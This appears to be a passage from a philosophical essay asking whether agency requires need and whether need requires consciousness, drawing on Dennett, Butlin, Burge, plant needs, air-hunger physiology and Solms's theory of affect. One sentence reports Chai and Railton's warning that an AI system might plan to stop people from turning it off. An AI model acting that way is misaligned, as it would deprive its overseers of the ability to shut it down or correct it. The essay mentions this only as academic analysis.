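Only an agent with no needs at all would refute the premise directly. An imaginary example is a being that cannot be damaged, uses no food or fuel, and will go on existing whatever it does. It likes patterns, so it arranges pebbles on a beach and puts them back whenever the tide scatters them. Theologians have long discussed God as an agent without needs. Thomas Aquinas wrote that only imperfect agents act from need, and that God, who gains nothing by creating the world, acts purely out of goodness. Spinoza thought this was incoherent. He argued that if God acted for an end, God would have to want something he lacked, so a perfect being could have no purposes.

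Spinoza's argument implies that the pebble-arranger has a need, because it lacks the pattern whenever the pebbles are out of place. But it would not be damaged or cease to exist if the pebbles stayed scattered, so this lack isn't an organismic need. It needs the pebbles only to make the pattern, just as the chess program needs a rook to give a particular checkmate.

The replies about the hunger striker don't help here. The being never had earlier needs from which its aim could derive, and if its liking for patterns cannot fade, its way of life is not precarious either. A defender could say that such a being is impossible, because everything physical that acts uses energy and wears out. That may well be true, but it would make the premise a fact about agents in our universe, not part of what agency is. Wearing out is also not enough to support the argument, since a car wears out but does nothing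 to keep itself going.

Someone who holds that agency requires need has one option left, which is to deny that the indestructible pebble-arranger really likes patterns, on the ground that nothing is at stake for it. Someone persuaded by the example will answer that the pattern is at stake for it because it wants the pattern. They disagree about whether wanting something is enough to give an agent a stake, or whether the agent must already have a stake before it can want anything. Intuitions about the example are unlikely to settle that. But if need is essential to agency, accounts of agency that omit it should go wrong somewhere.

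### Accounts that leave need out

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account is based on prediction. To take the *intentional stance* towards something is to assume that it is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its circumstances, and expect it to act accordingly. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett argued that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail this way really does have beliefs and desires. The method works for people and chess programs, but it adds nothing for a lectern, because we can predict that a lectern will stay where it is without supposing that it wants to. Dennett accepted that thermostats barely qualify. If a thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees and "believes" that it is at 18, we can expect it to turn on the heating.

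If we attribute goals only on the basis of what predicts behavior, we can attribute them to the wrong thing. When a child steers a radio-controlled car after a cat, we can predict the car's path by supposing that the car wants to catch the cat, but the goal is the child's. To tell whose goal it is, we have to look at what controls the car as well as how it moves.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, borrows Dennett's test as a starting point and adds further requirements for higher degrees of agency. On this account, agency has five dimensions:

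- *Goal-directedness*: the system seeks out certain states in many different situations and restores them after disturbances.
- *Autonomy*: it starts its own behaviour and relies on what it has learned.
- *Efficacy*: it affects the world without someone else as intermediary.
- *Planning*: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time.
- *Intentionality*: it acts for reasons.

A system can score high on one dimension of agency and low on another, but anything without minimal goal-directedness is not an agent. A robot that moved entirely at random would fail this requirement, even though nobody else started its movements. A pocket calculator also fails because there is no state it keeps seeking out, while chess engines and all living things pass.

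At a higher level of goal-directedness, a system represents an outcome's value separately from which action leads to it. Psychologists can test for this by training a rat to press a lever for food, then making that food unappealing by pairing it with illness away from the lever. A rat that presses less when it returns to the lever is using what it knows about the outcome, while one that presses as before is acting from habit.

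By Dung's minimal standard, a thermostat seems to be an agent, since it brings the room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window. It would score very low, because it neither learns nor plans. But the account is poor evidence against the Need premise, because Dung assumes that artificial systems can be agents. Dung does so because a framework for comparing them would be of little use otherwise. The assumption is sensible for that purpose, but a defender of the premise would not grant it.

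In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin argues that the basic difference between agents and other things lies in how they came to behave as they do. The account starts from Fred Dretske's theory, in which what matters is learning. An engineer connects a thermostat's sensor to the boiler, whereas an animal's own experience can connect a smell with a movement. Butlin argues that only some kinds of learning are enough. *Reinforcement learning* gives a program goals, because the program learns to value outputs for what they lead to later. *Supervised learning*, in which a program learns to match each input with a correct output, such as a label for a photograph, does not give it goals.

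Suppose, for example, that a house takes an hour to warm up and its owner gets up at seven. The designer of the heating controller sets the reward at −1 for an hour of heating and +5 if the room is warm at seven. At six o'clock, heating earns −1 and waiting earns 0, so a controller that maximised only the next reward would wait. Over the whole period, however, heating at six earns −1 + 5 = 4 and waiting still earns 0. Through trial and error, a reinforcement learner would come to switch on the boiler at six for the sake of the warm room at seven.

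So Butlin's account excludes the ordinary thermostat but would include this one. It also attributes the goal to the right system, the controller, whose own history of trials explains why it heats the house at six. But the designer chose the +5 reward. If the designer had rewarded cold rooms instead, the controller would have learned to keep the house cold and been no worse off. It therefore has a goal in Butlin's sense, but only an assigned one in Tomczyk's.

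Tyler Burge's account of agency in *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009) covers only living things, so thermostats fall outside it. On this account, an organism can act without having beliefs or even perception. Its behaviour counts as action when it comes from the whole organism's central capacities for behaviour rather than from a subsystem such as the gut. Even *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that swims by beating its hair-like cilia, can qualify. The definition does not include need, but since all organisms have needs, none of Burge's examples could refute the premise that agency requires need.

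Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, objects that Burge's account is trivial because no observation could refute it. It is hard to say what makes a capacity "central". Pollon considers defining the term by the central nervous system, which *Paramecium* doesn't have, or by the cell nucleus. Definitions don't have to be refutable as predictions do, but this one has to distinguish actions from other movements, and it can't until "central" has a clear meaning.

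Pollon's own proposal reintroduces need. It holds that simple organisms move towards the best overall place available, given several features of their surroundings that affect their biological needs and often conflict. The single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas*, for instance, needs light but can be damaged by too much of it. The proposal helps to distinguish action from other behaviour, but because it is built on biological needs, it cannot also be independent evidence that agency requires them.

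Babcock and McShea go furthest in separating agency from need. On their *field theory*, a thing moves towards a goal when a larger structure surrounds and guides it. For example, some beetles use polarised light from the sky to steer as they roll balls of dung away from the pile, and they get lost when researchers block their view upwards. Such guidance is very common, and even a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed. Agency requires the guiding structure to be inside the system. A swimmer caught in a rip current and a swimmer escaping from noisy children may follow the same path out to sea, but only the second is guided from within, by the brain state that corresponds to wanting quiet.

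A hurricane has some agency on this theory, because its rotating winds shape the eye and eye wall within it. Thermostats would then be hard to exclude, since a thermostat's sensor controls its switch. The theory also implies that a bacterium has more agency outside a food gradient, where nothing external guides it, than inside one, even if it starves as a result. Babcock and McShea welcome this implication. They think that agency, like many biological traits, benefits its owner most in moderation.

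But a hiker whose map blows away has less outside guidance without becoming more of an agent. Field theory seems to measure independence rather than the capacity to act. The starving bacterium doesn't show agency without need either, because it badly needs food. The hurricane is the only example left, and it won't convince anyone who doubts that hurricanes act.

### Programs that work for hours

Since the hurricane is a doubtful agent and the pebble-arranger is imaginary, artificial systems offer a better test. Some programs based on language models can now look for a fault in a large piece of software by dividing the task into steps, running tests, keeping notes on what has failed and trying something else. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures such abilities by the length of task a system completes about half the time, where length is how long the task takes skilled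 people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current set of tasks.

Such a program's upkeep doesn't depend on whether it finds the fault. Its files stay on the company's servers either way, and technicians keep the machines running. Companies' tendency to keep successful models in service doesn't mean that the program needs to succeed. A corkscrew doesn't need to open bottles either, even though manufacturers keep making good ones.

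The accounts disagree about whether this program is an agent:

| Account | Is a thermostat an agent? | Is a program that completes long software tasks an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Yes, but only just | Yes |
| Dung | Apparently, at the lowest level | Yes, with a much higher score for planning |
| Butlin | Not unless reinforcement learning shaped its behaviour | Yes, if reinforcement learning shaped its behaviour |
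| Burge | No, since the account concerns organisms | No, for the same reason |
| Babcock and McShea | Perhaps slightly | Probably to some degree, if its parts control one another at several levels |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | No | No |

In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Barandiaran and Lola Almendros applied the three conditions from the 2009 definition to language models. They concluded that a model such as ChatGPT fails the individuality condition because its own activity does not produce it, and the normativity condition because it does not generate its own norms or goals. It also partly fails the asymmetry condition because it is not the origin and sustained source of its interactions. They compared ChatGPT to a library that talks. The asymmetry objection is somewhat weaker now that a program can spend hours choosing its own steps after one instruction. The other two objections are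 as strong as before, since neither depends on how long or how well the program works.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also deny that current systems are genuine agents. They argue that AI systems merely optimise objectives that someone specified in advance, and they contrast this rigidity with a bacterium's continuous adjustment to its surroundings. But *E. coli* also relies largely on a fixed pathway, and no individual cell chose its goal or can revise it. If rigidity rules out agency, the bacterium isn't an agent either. The better reason for treating the two differently is that the bacterium's life depends on the outcome. But this difference shows that the program isn't acting only if agency requires such a stake.

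Chai and Railton (2025) take the opposite view in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026. They describe agency in terms of seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations about the value of possible actions, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all of this more or less independently. They do not include need. On their account, a light switch with a motion sensor has hardly any agency, and the same presumably goes for a thermostat. But they see little reason to deny that a robotic vacuum cleaner is a simple agent if it learns a map of the room and checks the floor for dust. They also count the larva of a sponge, which swims towards light and looks for a place to settle, as a simple agent. The larva and the vacuum cleaner differ from a grain of sand in a current, even if all three trace the same path, because they use information and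 internal resources to get something done.

Chai and Railton acknowledge that people still set most of the goals of AI systems, and that the systems' freedom is mainly in how they pursue them, but they don't think this rules out agency. They also expect agents in general to share an interest in having the freedom, security and resources that their goals require, and they warn that an AI system might make plans to stop people from turning it off. Such a system's need to stay on would depend on its goal, and it would no longer have that need if its instructions were to shut itself down. The Need premise instead relies on goals that depend on needs, as when a bacterium pursues sugar because it needs sugar.

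Tomczyk offers a way to count the program's work as action without calling the program an agent. A person and a device that continually affect each other can form a single extended system, which can meet the 2009 conditions even though only the person is alive. The person supplies the goal and the standard of success, and the device does some of the work. Tomczyk leaves wholly artificial agents for separate treatment but does not rule them out.

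This describes a programmer who exchanges suggestions with an AI system every few seconds, but not one who gives the system a task and goes to bed, because the two then exchange nothing for eight hours. The programmer may still be acting through the system all night, as someone acts through a time bomb, but did not choose the particular steps and may not understand them the next morning. If one repair fails a test and the system tries another, the explanation for the second attempt lies in the system.

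Judged by the four marks of concern that Yin and Wu propose, this program still lacks a variable on which its own working order depends. Its operator may limit how much computing it can use, and a shrinking allowance could affect everything it does. But if the allowance runs out, only the current run stops, and the program remains intact. An engineer might build a machine whose working order did depend on such a variable, but the programs now in use complete their tasks without one.

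The program is a serious problem for the Need premise, because it selects means, corrects mistakes and persists towards an end without organismic needs. Jonas and his successors may be right that need explains how the first goals arose in a world with nobody to assign them, but need doesn't seem to be required for pursuing a goal once a system has one. Defenders of the premise can reserve the word "agent" for systems whose goals come from their own needs. That use is coherent and marks a real difference between the bacterium and the program. But it makes the Need premise true by definition, and the conclusion that every agent is conscious would then cover only systems with needs.

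## Can there be need without consciousness?

A tomato plant dies without water. If it needs water and feels nothing, the Consciousness premise is false. Plants have no nervous system, and most biologists see no good evidence that they feel anything. A few researchers suspect that plants are conscious, and if they are right, the tomato plant is not a counterexample. But anyone who infers that plants are conscious from their need for water has already assumed the premise.

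It is more promising to deny that the plant has needs in the sense that matters. That depends on what a need is.

### Does a plant have needs?

In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that to say an organism needs a certain environment is to say that "it won't flourish unless it has it". Her analysis applies without modification to the tomato plant and, like McLeod's account, to a dandelion that the gardener is trying to kill.

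In "Claims of Need" (1985), David Wiggins argues that to need something, in the basic sense, is to be unable to avoid harm without it. If a man says he needs £200 to buy a suit, we can agree that the suit costs £200 and still say he doesn't need the money, because he doesn't need the suit. To show that he needs the suit, he would have to show that his life will suffer without it. Colton's *To Have a Need* (2023) makes the definition more precise. A person needs something if there is at least one realistic future in which they escape harm, and they have that thing in every such future.

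Colton objects that Wiggins's test excludes too much. Someone stranded in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt needs a fire, and also needs warm clothes. But either could save them, so they survive without the fire in some futures and without the clothes in others, and by Wiggins's test they need neither. Colton instead compares what would happen with the thing and without it. Roughly, people need something if some stretch of their lives would fall further short of going well without it than with it.

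The tomato plant has needs under Wiggins's test if drought *harms* it, and could have them under Colton's if a plant's life can go well or badly. Colton writes only about people, and leaves open whether a good life consists in flourishing, pleasure or something else. A plant can flourish but presumably can't feel pleasure, so Colton's analysis does not settle whether it has needs.

According to Garrett Thomson's *Needs* (1987), A needs X when X is, in the circumstances, a necessary condition of A's doing or being something. The need is instrumental if that something is one of A's aims, and fundamental if it is A's not suffering serious harm. In a passage quoted in Shaw's *The Necessity of 'Need'* (2023), Thomson says that inanimate things such as Jupiter can need something but cannot *have* needs, because they have no aims and nothing can harm them. Drought damages a tomato plant, but Thomson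 reserves having needs for living things that can have aims as well as suffer harm, and explains harm by the interests that lie behind our desires. A plant has no desires, so it is doubtful whether it has fundamental needs on this account.

Shaw agrees that needing something differs from having a need for it. An evil king may say that Tom needs to be executed, but nobody would conclude that Tom *has a need* to be executed. Conversely, a heroin addict in withdrawal may have a need to inject without needing to. Shaw argues that when we say someone has a need, we typically mean that something is necessary for that individual's own welfare. On this account, whether the tomato plant has needs depends on whether plants have any welfare.

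Some philosophers defend a view that would exclude plants more directly. They hold that every need is for some end, and that a claim about need is incomplete until we know the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of Mary, who needs a hat, perhaps because she wants to avoid sunburn. If only beings with minds have ends, then only they have needs of their own, and the tomato plant needs water only because its gardener wants tomatoes.

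McLeod (2015), in *Two Philosophies of Needs*, replies with a dilemma. If ends have to be mental, the view implies that wild plants in a world without minds would need nothing, which is hard to believe. If ends can include biological functions, such as drawing up water, the view no longer excludes plants. Per-Erik Liss, one of the philosophers McLeod criticises, accepts that a man who doesn't want food because he intends to starve himself to death doesn't need food. That seems wrong in the case of hunger strikes, where a prisoner's fast puts pressure on the government because she still needs the food she refuses.

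### Needs that nobody feels

In 1939 the American surgeon John Crandon stopped eating anything that contained vitamin C. Within about six weeks, his colleagues could detect none in his blood plasma. But when they cut his back after three months, the wound healed normally. Signs of scurvy appeared in his skin only after more than four months. A second wound, made after six months, did not heal until he took the vitamin.

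When Crandon began to need vitamin C depends on the kind of need. McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, distinguishes a *dispositional* need, which a person must satisfy every so often, from an *occurrent* one, which they must satisfy now or they will suffer. Crandon had the dispositional need all along, as everyone does. It became occurrent when going any longer without the vitamin would damage his body, whether or not he had noticed anything.

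A patient under deep general anaesthesia also needs oxygen without feeling the need. If the supply fails, brain damage can begin within minutes. The patient cannot complain of breathlessness, so the anaesthetist relies on a monitor that measures blood oxygen.

These cases alone do not refute the Consciousness premise, because Crandon was conscious and the patient will be again after the operation. A defender could reasonably say that the premise concerns beings capable of experience, even if they are not currently having any. A full counterexample has to be something that never has experiences, which seems to be true of the tomato plant.

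McLeod even argues that nobody ever feels a need. Thirst is a sign that the body needs water, much as pain can be a sign of disease, but the sign and the need are separate. A man made thirsty by a medicine does not necessarily need a drink, and someone with a stomach injury may be desperately thirsty but have to avoid drinking. On this view, a "felt need" is a need together with a feeling that normally accompanies it. McLeod quotes an opponent who claims that a person growing faint for lack of oxygen can be said to feel that need. The physiology of breathing supports McLeod, although the opponent's claim sounds plausible because few feelings are as urgent as being unable to breathe.

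### What air hunger detects

When people hold their breath, the urge to breathe comes mainly from carbon dioxide building up in the blood. The carbon dioxide makes the fluid around the brainstem more acidic, and cells there respond by driving the breathing muscles harder. If breathing cannot keep up with this drive, people feel what physiologists call *air hunger*.

Some physiologists thought that air hunger came from the straining breathing muscles. In the 1960s Moran Campbell and colleagues reported that volunteers paralysed with curare could go without breathing for minutes without distress. But in 1990 Robert Banzett and colleagues got a different result. They completely paralysed four volunteers, ventilated them mechanically at a fixed rate and depth, and gave them plenty of oxygen. When the researchers raised the level of carbon dioxide in the gas, the volunteers felt air hunger much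 as they had before the paralysis. So air hunger can occur when the breathing muscles cannot contract and there is no shortage of oxygen.

A person can also lack oxygen without feeling breathless. Sensors in the neck detect low oxygen, but they respond strongly only after the level has fallen a long way. When they do make a person breathe harder, this removes carbon dioxide, which weakens the urge to breathe. Someone who walks into a tank full of nitrogen can go on exhaling carbon dioxide normally and may collapse within a few breaths, with little or no warning. At high altitude, lack of oxygen can cause tingling or cheerful confusion instead of breathlessness, so pilots practise recognising their own symptoms in low-pressure chambers. In 2005 the crew of a Helios Airways flight from Cyprus misread the warning that their cabin had not pressurised and then lost consciousness, and all 121 people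 on board died.

Swimmers who breathe fast and deeply before a dive run a similar risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that a swimmer's urge to surface becomes irresistible when the carbon dioxide in their blood reaches 50 units, that this level rises by 5 units a minute, and that they will black out from lack of oxygen after three minutes. From a normal starting level of 40, the urge becomes irresistible after (50 − 40)/5 = 2 minutes, a minute before they would black out. Overbreathing can lower the starting level to 30, but it adds little oxygen, because blood leaving the lungs already carries nearly as much as it can hold. The urge then becomes irresistible only after (50 − 30)/5 = 4 minutes, a minute after the swimmer has blacked out.

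Low oxygen can cause air hunger. In 2003 Shakeeb Moosavi, Banzett and colleagues found that it caused as much air hunger as high carbon dioxide when both produced an equally strong drive to breathe and a ventilator kept the volunteers from breathing more. So the feeling seems to track how far breathing falls short of the brainstem's drive to breathe. Air hunger is usually a good guide to what the body needs, but either can occur without the other.

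A defender of the Consciousness premise can accept all of this. A smoke alarm is still a fire alarm even though it sometimes misses a fire and sometimes goes off when someone burns toast. Similarly, air hunger can be the means by which a conscious creature registers a need, even if it is unreliable in a tank of nitrogen. But the experiments rule out the view that the need for oxygen *consists in* the feeling, so a defender must give another reason why only conscious things can have needs.

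### Does the lack have to matter to the one who lacks it?

Need might require consciousness because a lack is a need, properly speaking, only if it matters to the one who lacks something. A tomato plant requires water to survive, just as a car requires oil to run, but going without doesn't matter to either of them.

Joel Feinberg defended something close to this in "The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations" (1974). He argued that interests consist of desires and aims, which require at least rudimentary awareness, so mindless things have no interests of their own. He granted that a tree needs sunshine and water, in the sense that it cannot grow without them. But he thought this creates no claim on the tree's behalf, because people assign plants their functions to suit human interests. That last step is doubtful, since nobody assigned the dandelion a function. Feinberg also denied only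 that trees have interests, not that they have needs, so using his argument to support the Consciousness premise requires the further claim that whatever has needs has interests.

Tony Bland, the patient in *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), was in a persistent vegetative state, and his doctors believed that he had permanently lost all awareness. Everyone agreed that he would die without artificial feeding. Lord Mustill, one of the judges, nevertheless concluded that Bland had "no best interests of any kind", and the court allowed the doctors to stop feeding him. On Lord Mustill's reasoning, Bland's body required food but he no longer had a stake in getting it.

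*Irrelevant Interests?* (2009), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, argues that the word "interests" has two senses. Water is in a plant's *biological* interests only in the sense that the plant will wither without it. Someone's *normative* interests are what it is desirable for them to have for their own sake. Chappell illustrates the difference with a *zombie*, an imaginary being that is physically identical to a conscious person but has no experiences. The person and the zombie have the same biology, so they have the same biological interests. Suppose someone insults each of them behind their back, with no further effects. We can sensibly think that the insult is bad for the person, even if this isn't obviously true, but not that it damages anyone's biology. So when we say the insult might be bad for the person, we must be using a different sense of "interests".

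Chappell also argues that nothing is desirable for a plant's sake, because a plant has no point of view from which anything could be better or worse. If something were desirable for a plant's sake, we would have some moral reason to want the plant to have it. Someone who finds it absurd to water a dandelion for the dandelion's sake should therefore deny that drought harms the dandelion in the normative sense.

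The argument about the insult is persuasive but limited. Chappell accepts in the comments on the post that it was mainly meant to show that there are two *concepts*, not that they apply to different things. It also leaves biological interests intact. If zombies are possible, a zombie that stops breathing needs oxygen just as its conscious twin would. At least for organismic needs, the zombie would then be an even closer counterexample to the Consciousness premise than the tomato plant.

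Philosophers disagree about what a being must have for anything to be good for it. On a simple version of the view that getting what we want is good for us, experience might seem unnecessary, since a chess program that "wants" to protect its queen would benefit whenever the queen was safe. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues against this by distinguishing two kinds of desire. In one sense, people desire whatever they intentionally try to bring about. In the other, they desire only what moves them emotionally, at least under the right conditions. Mogensen holds that only satisfying emotional desires makes a life go better, because nothing can be good for someone if it never moves them. For instance, a lawyer may sincerely believe that small-town life would be best for him, yet become glum and listless whenever he tries it. Mogensen thinks the lawyer is wrong about what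 would be good for him.

If this is right, consciousness alone may not be enough for a lack to matter. In *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, Shepherd (2024) discusses David Chalmers's example of Vulcans, imaginary beings who are conscious but have no pleasant or unpleasant feelings. They may still want to advance science or raise a family. David DeGrazia, who considers similar beings, says that nothing seems to be at stake for someone who doesn't care emotionally whether their aims succeed. Chalmers, however, thinks that killing a Vulcan would be monstrous. Shepherd is drawn to both judgements, but argues that if a Vulcan's aims matter even though nothing feels good or bad to it, it is hard to say why they would stop mattering if it were not conscious at all. Jonathan Birch's answer is that a Vulcan consciously registers whether its aims succeed. Shepherd replies that a zombie, which has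 no consciousness, can register this too, and that it is unclear why registering it consciously should make the difference.

Even the link between affect and consciousness is open to dispute. In other work, Mogensen argues that affective states can occur without phenomenal consciousness, so a being without experience could benefit from having its desires satisfied. Some evidence suggests that people can have unconscious affect. Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger reported in 2005 that thirsty volunteers drank more after being shown happy faces too briefly to notice them, though they reported no change in how they felt. But the volunteers may have had a faint feeling that they failed to report, and they were conscious in other ways, so much more evidence would be needed to show that a creature with no experiences could have emotions. Still, anyone who claims that a lack matters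 only to a conscious being needs to argue for it, and can't just treat it as part of the meaning of "matters".

### The case for biological interests

Some environmental philosophers deny that a lack must matter to someone to count as a need. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), Paul Taylor described each organism as a "teleological centre of life", meaning that its activities work together to maintain it and allow it to develop and reproduce. He argued that it therefore has a good of its own, whether or not it takes an interest in anything. We can help or harm a tree without helping or harming anyone else, whereas what is good for a machine depends on its makers' purposes. Taylor thought that establishing duties to trees takes a further argument about the place of human beings in nature.

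Gary Varner argued in *In Nature's Interests?* (1998) that even people have interests that do not depend on what they want. Sailors had an interest in getting vitamin C long before anyone had heard of it. Feinberg's supporters could reply that the sailors would have wanted it if they had known what it did, but that explanation is much less natural for a cat, because it is hard to say what a cat would want if it understood nutrition. Varner suggested that an organism has an interest in its organs performing the functions for which natural selection favoured them. On this account, the tomato plant has an interest in its roots taking up water, because selection favoured roots that do so.

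The defender can answer that vitamin C was good for the sailors because scurvy is painful and kills people who want to live. The cat also suffers if its diet is bad, so neither example shows that an organism without feelings has interests. Varner's account also implies that spawning is in a sockeye salmon's interests, because its reproductive organs are performing their function. This is odd, since the salmon dies shortly afterward and it is hard to see what it gains.

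However, the Consciousness premise can fail even if Taylor and Varner are wrong about interests, because it is about needs. A plant can need water even if its death harms nobody in Chappell's normative sense. A more serious worry is that this makes needs too common. Shaw quotes the philosopher Dennis Stampe, who points out that people say a fire needs oxygen, though a fire is not alive. If needing something only means stopping without it, the tomato plant is no different from the fire. But a plant short of water closes the pores in its leaves to slow its losses, while a fire does nothing to conserve oxygen. This kind of regulation, which also separates a bacterium from a candle flame, gives us a reason to say that plants have organismic needs and fires have only conditional ones, without assuming that plants feel anything.

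### Testing the argument for a single sense of "need"

A defender can still insist that only lacks that matter to someone are real needs. But the main argument for the Need premise was that a bacterium whose receptors worked backwards would starve, which concerns what the bacterium requires to survive and does not show that starving matters to it. Mogensen also describes a possible agent, Artemis, who reflects on what is worth doing and acts on her conclusions, and argues that nothing in this description requires her to have emotions. If she has none, nothing is good or bad for her on Mogensen's view, so she would have no needs in the defender's sense. Mogensen allows that acting autonomously, as Artemis does, may require consciousness for other reasons, but those reasons would be unrelated to need.

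The table adds the defender's sense to the other three.

| What "need" means | Is it plausible that every agent has needs? | Is it plausible that whatever has needs is conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional need | Yes. Even a program that repairs software needs electricity to finish the job. | No. A fire needs oxygen to keep burning. |
| Organismic need | Yes for living agents, but the program is a counterexample unless we define agents as things with such needs. | No. The tomato plant needs water. |
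| Felt need | Only if we already have reason to think that every agent feels. | Yes, by definition. |
| A lack that matters to the one who lacks something | Doubtful. It is unclear whether starving matters to a bacterium, and Artemis may be a counterexample. | Fairly plausible, unless affect can occur without consciousness. |

No single sense of "need" makes both premises plausible without assuming that agents feel. The argument therefore still depends on the extra claim that a bodily lack leads to *action* only when the organism feels it.

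## Is feeling what turns a need into action?

Neuroscience offers some support for the claim that a bodily lack leads to action only when the organism feels the lack. Jaak Panksepp, Antonio Damasio and Mark Solms all think the most basic form of consciousness is *affect*, meaning feelings that are good or bad for whoever has them. They think affect evolved before conscious perception and thought, and that only a creature with affect can consciously perceive or think. If they are right, animals felt hungry before any of them consciously saw their food.

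Solms ties affect, or feeling, closely to *homeostasis*, which means keeping internal variables such as temperature within the range in which an organism survives. *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024) quotes a 2019 paper in which he wrote that moving away from the point where such a variable settles feels unpleasant, and returning to it feels pleasant. If so, a creature registers its needs by feeling them, but this does not yet explain why it has to feel them in order to act.

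### When reflexes fail

A healthy person's core temperature stays between about 36.5 and 37.5°C. If it rises a little, the person sweats, and it usually falls again before they notice. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) argue that natural selection has given animals reflexes and instincts, such as sweating, for the problems their ancestors often faced, and that feeling matters when those responses fail.

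Solms and colleagues give the example of animals in a burning building. Breathing normally keeps blood gases in balance, but it can't when the air contains too much carbon dioxide and too little oxygen. The animals have no instinct for this situation, so they start to behave more randomly. A few happen to find a way out, and the rest die. An animal that could feel itself suffocating would have a better chance, because it would register whether each thing it tried made things better or worse. It could turn back from a corridor where the feeling grew stronger and keep going where it eased. Solms and colleagues hold that feeling evolved because it makes this kind of choice possible, and that voluntary action depends on it.

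Air hunger fits this account fairly well, since it increases as breathing falls further short of the brainstem's drive to breathe. But it would not help everyone in a burning building, because carbon monoxide, which kills many people in fires, doesn't make them feel short of breath.

Animals also have several needs at once and can't attend to them all. Solms and colleagues point out that someone giving a long lecture may not feel the need to urinate until the end, although their bladder has been filling throughout. If the need becomes urgent enough, they feel it mid-lecture. So whether a need produces a feeling depends on how pressing it is, how pressing the other needs are, and what the person can do about them at the time. The body automatically deals with the needs that aren't felt.

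Solms and colleagues suggest that uncertainty plays the same role in perception. If an experimenter holds a line still relative to a person's eye, the line soon fades from view, which Solms and colleagues take as a sign that we stop being conscious of whatever we can predict. A simpler explanation is that many cells in the visual system respond mainly to change, so a still image sends the brain a weaker signal. A steady toothache is also quite predictable, but it doesn't fade. They could reply that the sufferer is still uncertain about how to stop the pain, but then consciousness wouldn't depend on how predictable the stimulus is.

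### Can an animal add its needs together?

According to Solms and colleagues, an animal's needs can't be added into a single total. Suppose the animal in the burning building is at 8/10 for overheating and 8/10 for suffocation. If only its total of 16/20 mattered, it could improve its position by getting away from the flames and ignoring the lack of oxygen, and it would suffocate.

An invented example shows how the mistake would happen. Suppose the animal dies if either need reaches 10, and it has three options.

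| Option | Overheating | Suffocation | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay where it is | 8 | 8 | 16 | 128 |
| Hide in a cool cupboard full of smoke | 1 | 10 | 11 | 101 |
| Run down a hot corridor to an open window | 9 | 4 | 13 | 97 |

An animal that minimised the sum would choose the cupboard and die. To survive, it has to track each need separately. Solms and colleagues conclude that needs differ in *kind*, as height differs from weight, and not just in amount. They suggest that distinct qualities of experience, such as feeling too hot and feeling breathless, may have evolved this way.

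The last column shows that a single number can still lead to the right choice if large needs count for disproportionately more. Solms and colleagues accept something like this in a footnote. They say that an organism must finally compare its options by a single criterion, but that it has to calculate that criterion from a model that keeps the needs separate. This is a good argument for separate measurements, but it doesn't show that the measurements must *feel* different, since a hospital database stores height and weight separately without experiencing either.

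In a comment reported in *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, Kevin Mitchell argues that because thirst and tiredness both feel bad, their signals must also have distinguishing qualities, or an organism would confuse them. But a label would prevent the confusion just as well. If signals for thirst and tiredness reach an animal's decision-making system along different nerve fibres, the system can tell them apart by where they arrive.

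### Does feeling require a cortex?

Most neuroscientists look for the basis of human consciousness in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Panksepp and Solms give a larger role to the upper brainstem, which evolved much earlier and helps control waking and breathing. Bjorn Merker developed a similar theory in 2007. According to *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, he argued that the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, brings information together in a way that is enough for conscious experience even without a cortex. *Animal welfare aspects in respect of the slaughter or killing*, a scientific opinion on pregnant livestock, says that in Merker's theory feelings are among the many variables that influence the decisions an animal makes after sensing its surroundings and before moving its muscles.

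Merker's best-known evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres before birth. Solms quotes his description of the research in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*. Merker joined an internet group for parents and carers, read more than 26,000 of their e-mails and saved about 1,200 informative ones. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families, whose children were between ten months and five years old, and recorded four hours of video. He concluded that the children were awake and responsive to their surroundings. This agreed with an earlier report by Alan Shewmon and colleagues, who had examined four such children and judged all of them conscious.

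These observations count against assuming that a child without most of the cortex must be unconscious, but they are weak evidence for a theory of where consciousness comes from. Merker chose which messages to keep, parents naturally look for signs of recognition in their children, and nobody compared the children with a control group. The ordinary neurological criteria test for responsiveness, which is not the same as experience. The children also still had some cortical tissue, according to *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*, which reproduces a brain scan showing a remnant of the frontal lobe.

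*The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits* describes a different kind of patient, a man whom Damasio had interviewed. An infection had completely destroyed his insula on both sides of his brain. One prominent theory treats this region of cortex as the seat of subjective feeling. Yet the man said he had a sense of self, and when Damasio asked him to imagine his mind was somebody else's, he asked when the brain transplant had taken place. His case is a serious problem for the theory, but it leaves open whether he was relying on the rest of his cortex.

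*Situational Understanding in the Human and the Machine* reports that damage to parts of the brainstem, either the periaqueductal grey in the midbrain or the nearby reticular structures, abolishes awareness, whereas animals without most of their cortex can still respond to their surroundings and learn a little. This shows that consciousness in an intact animal depends on the brainstem, but not that the brainstem produces it, because the brainstem might only enable other regions to do so.

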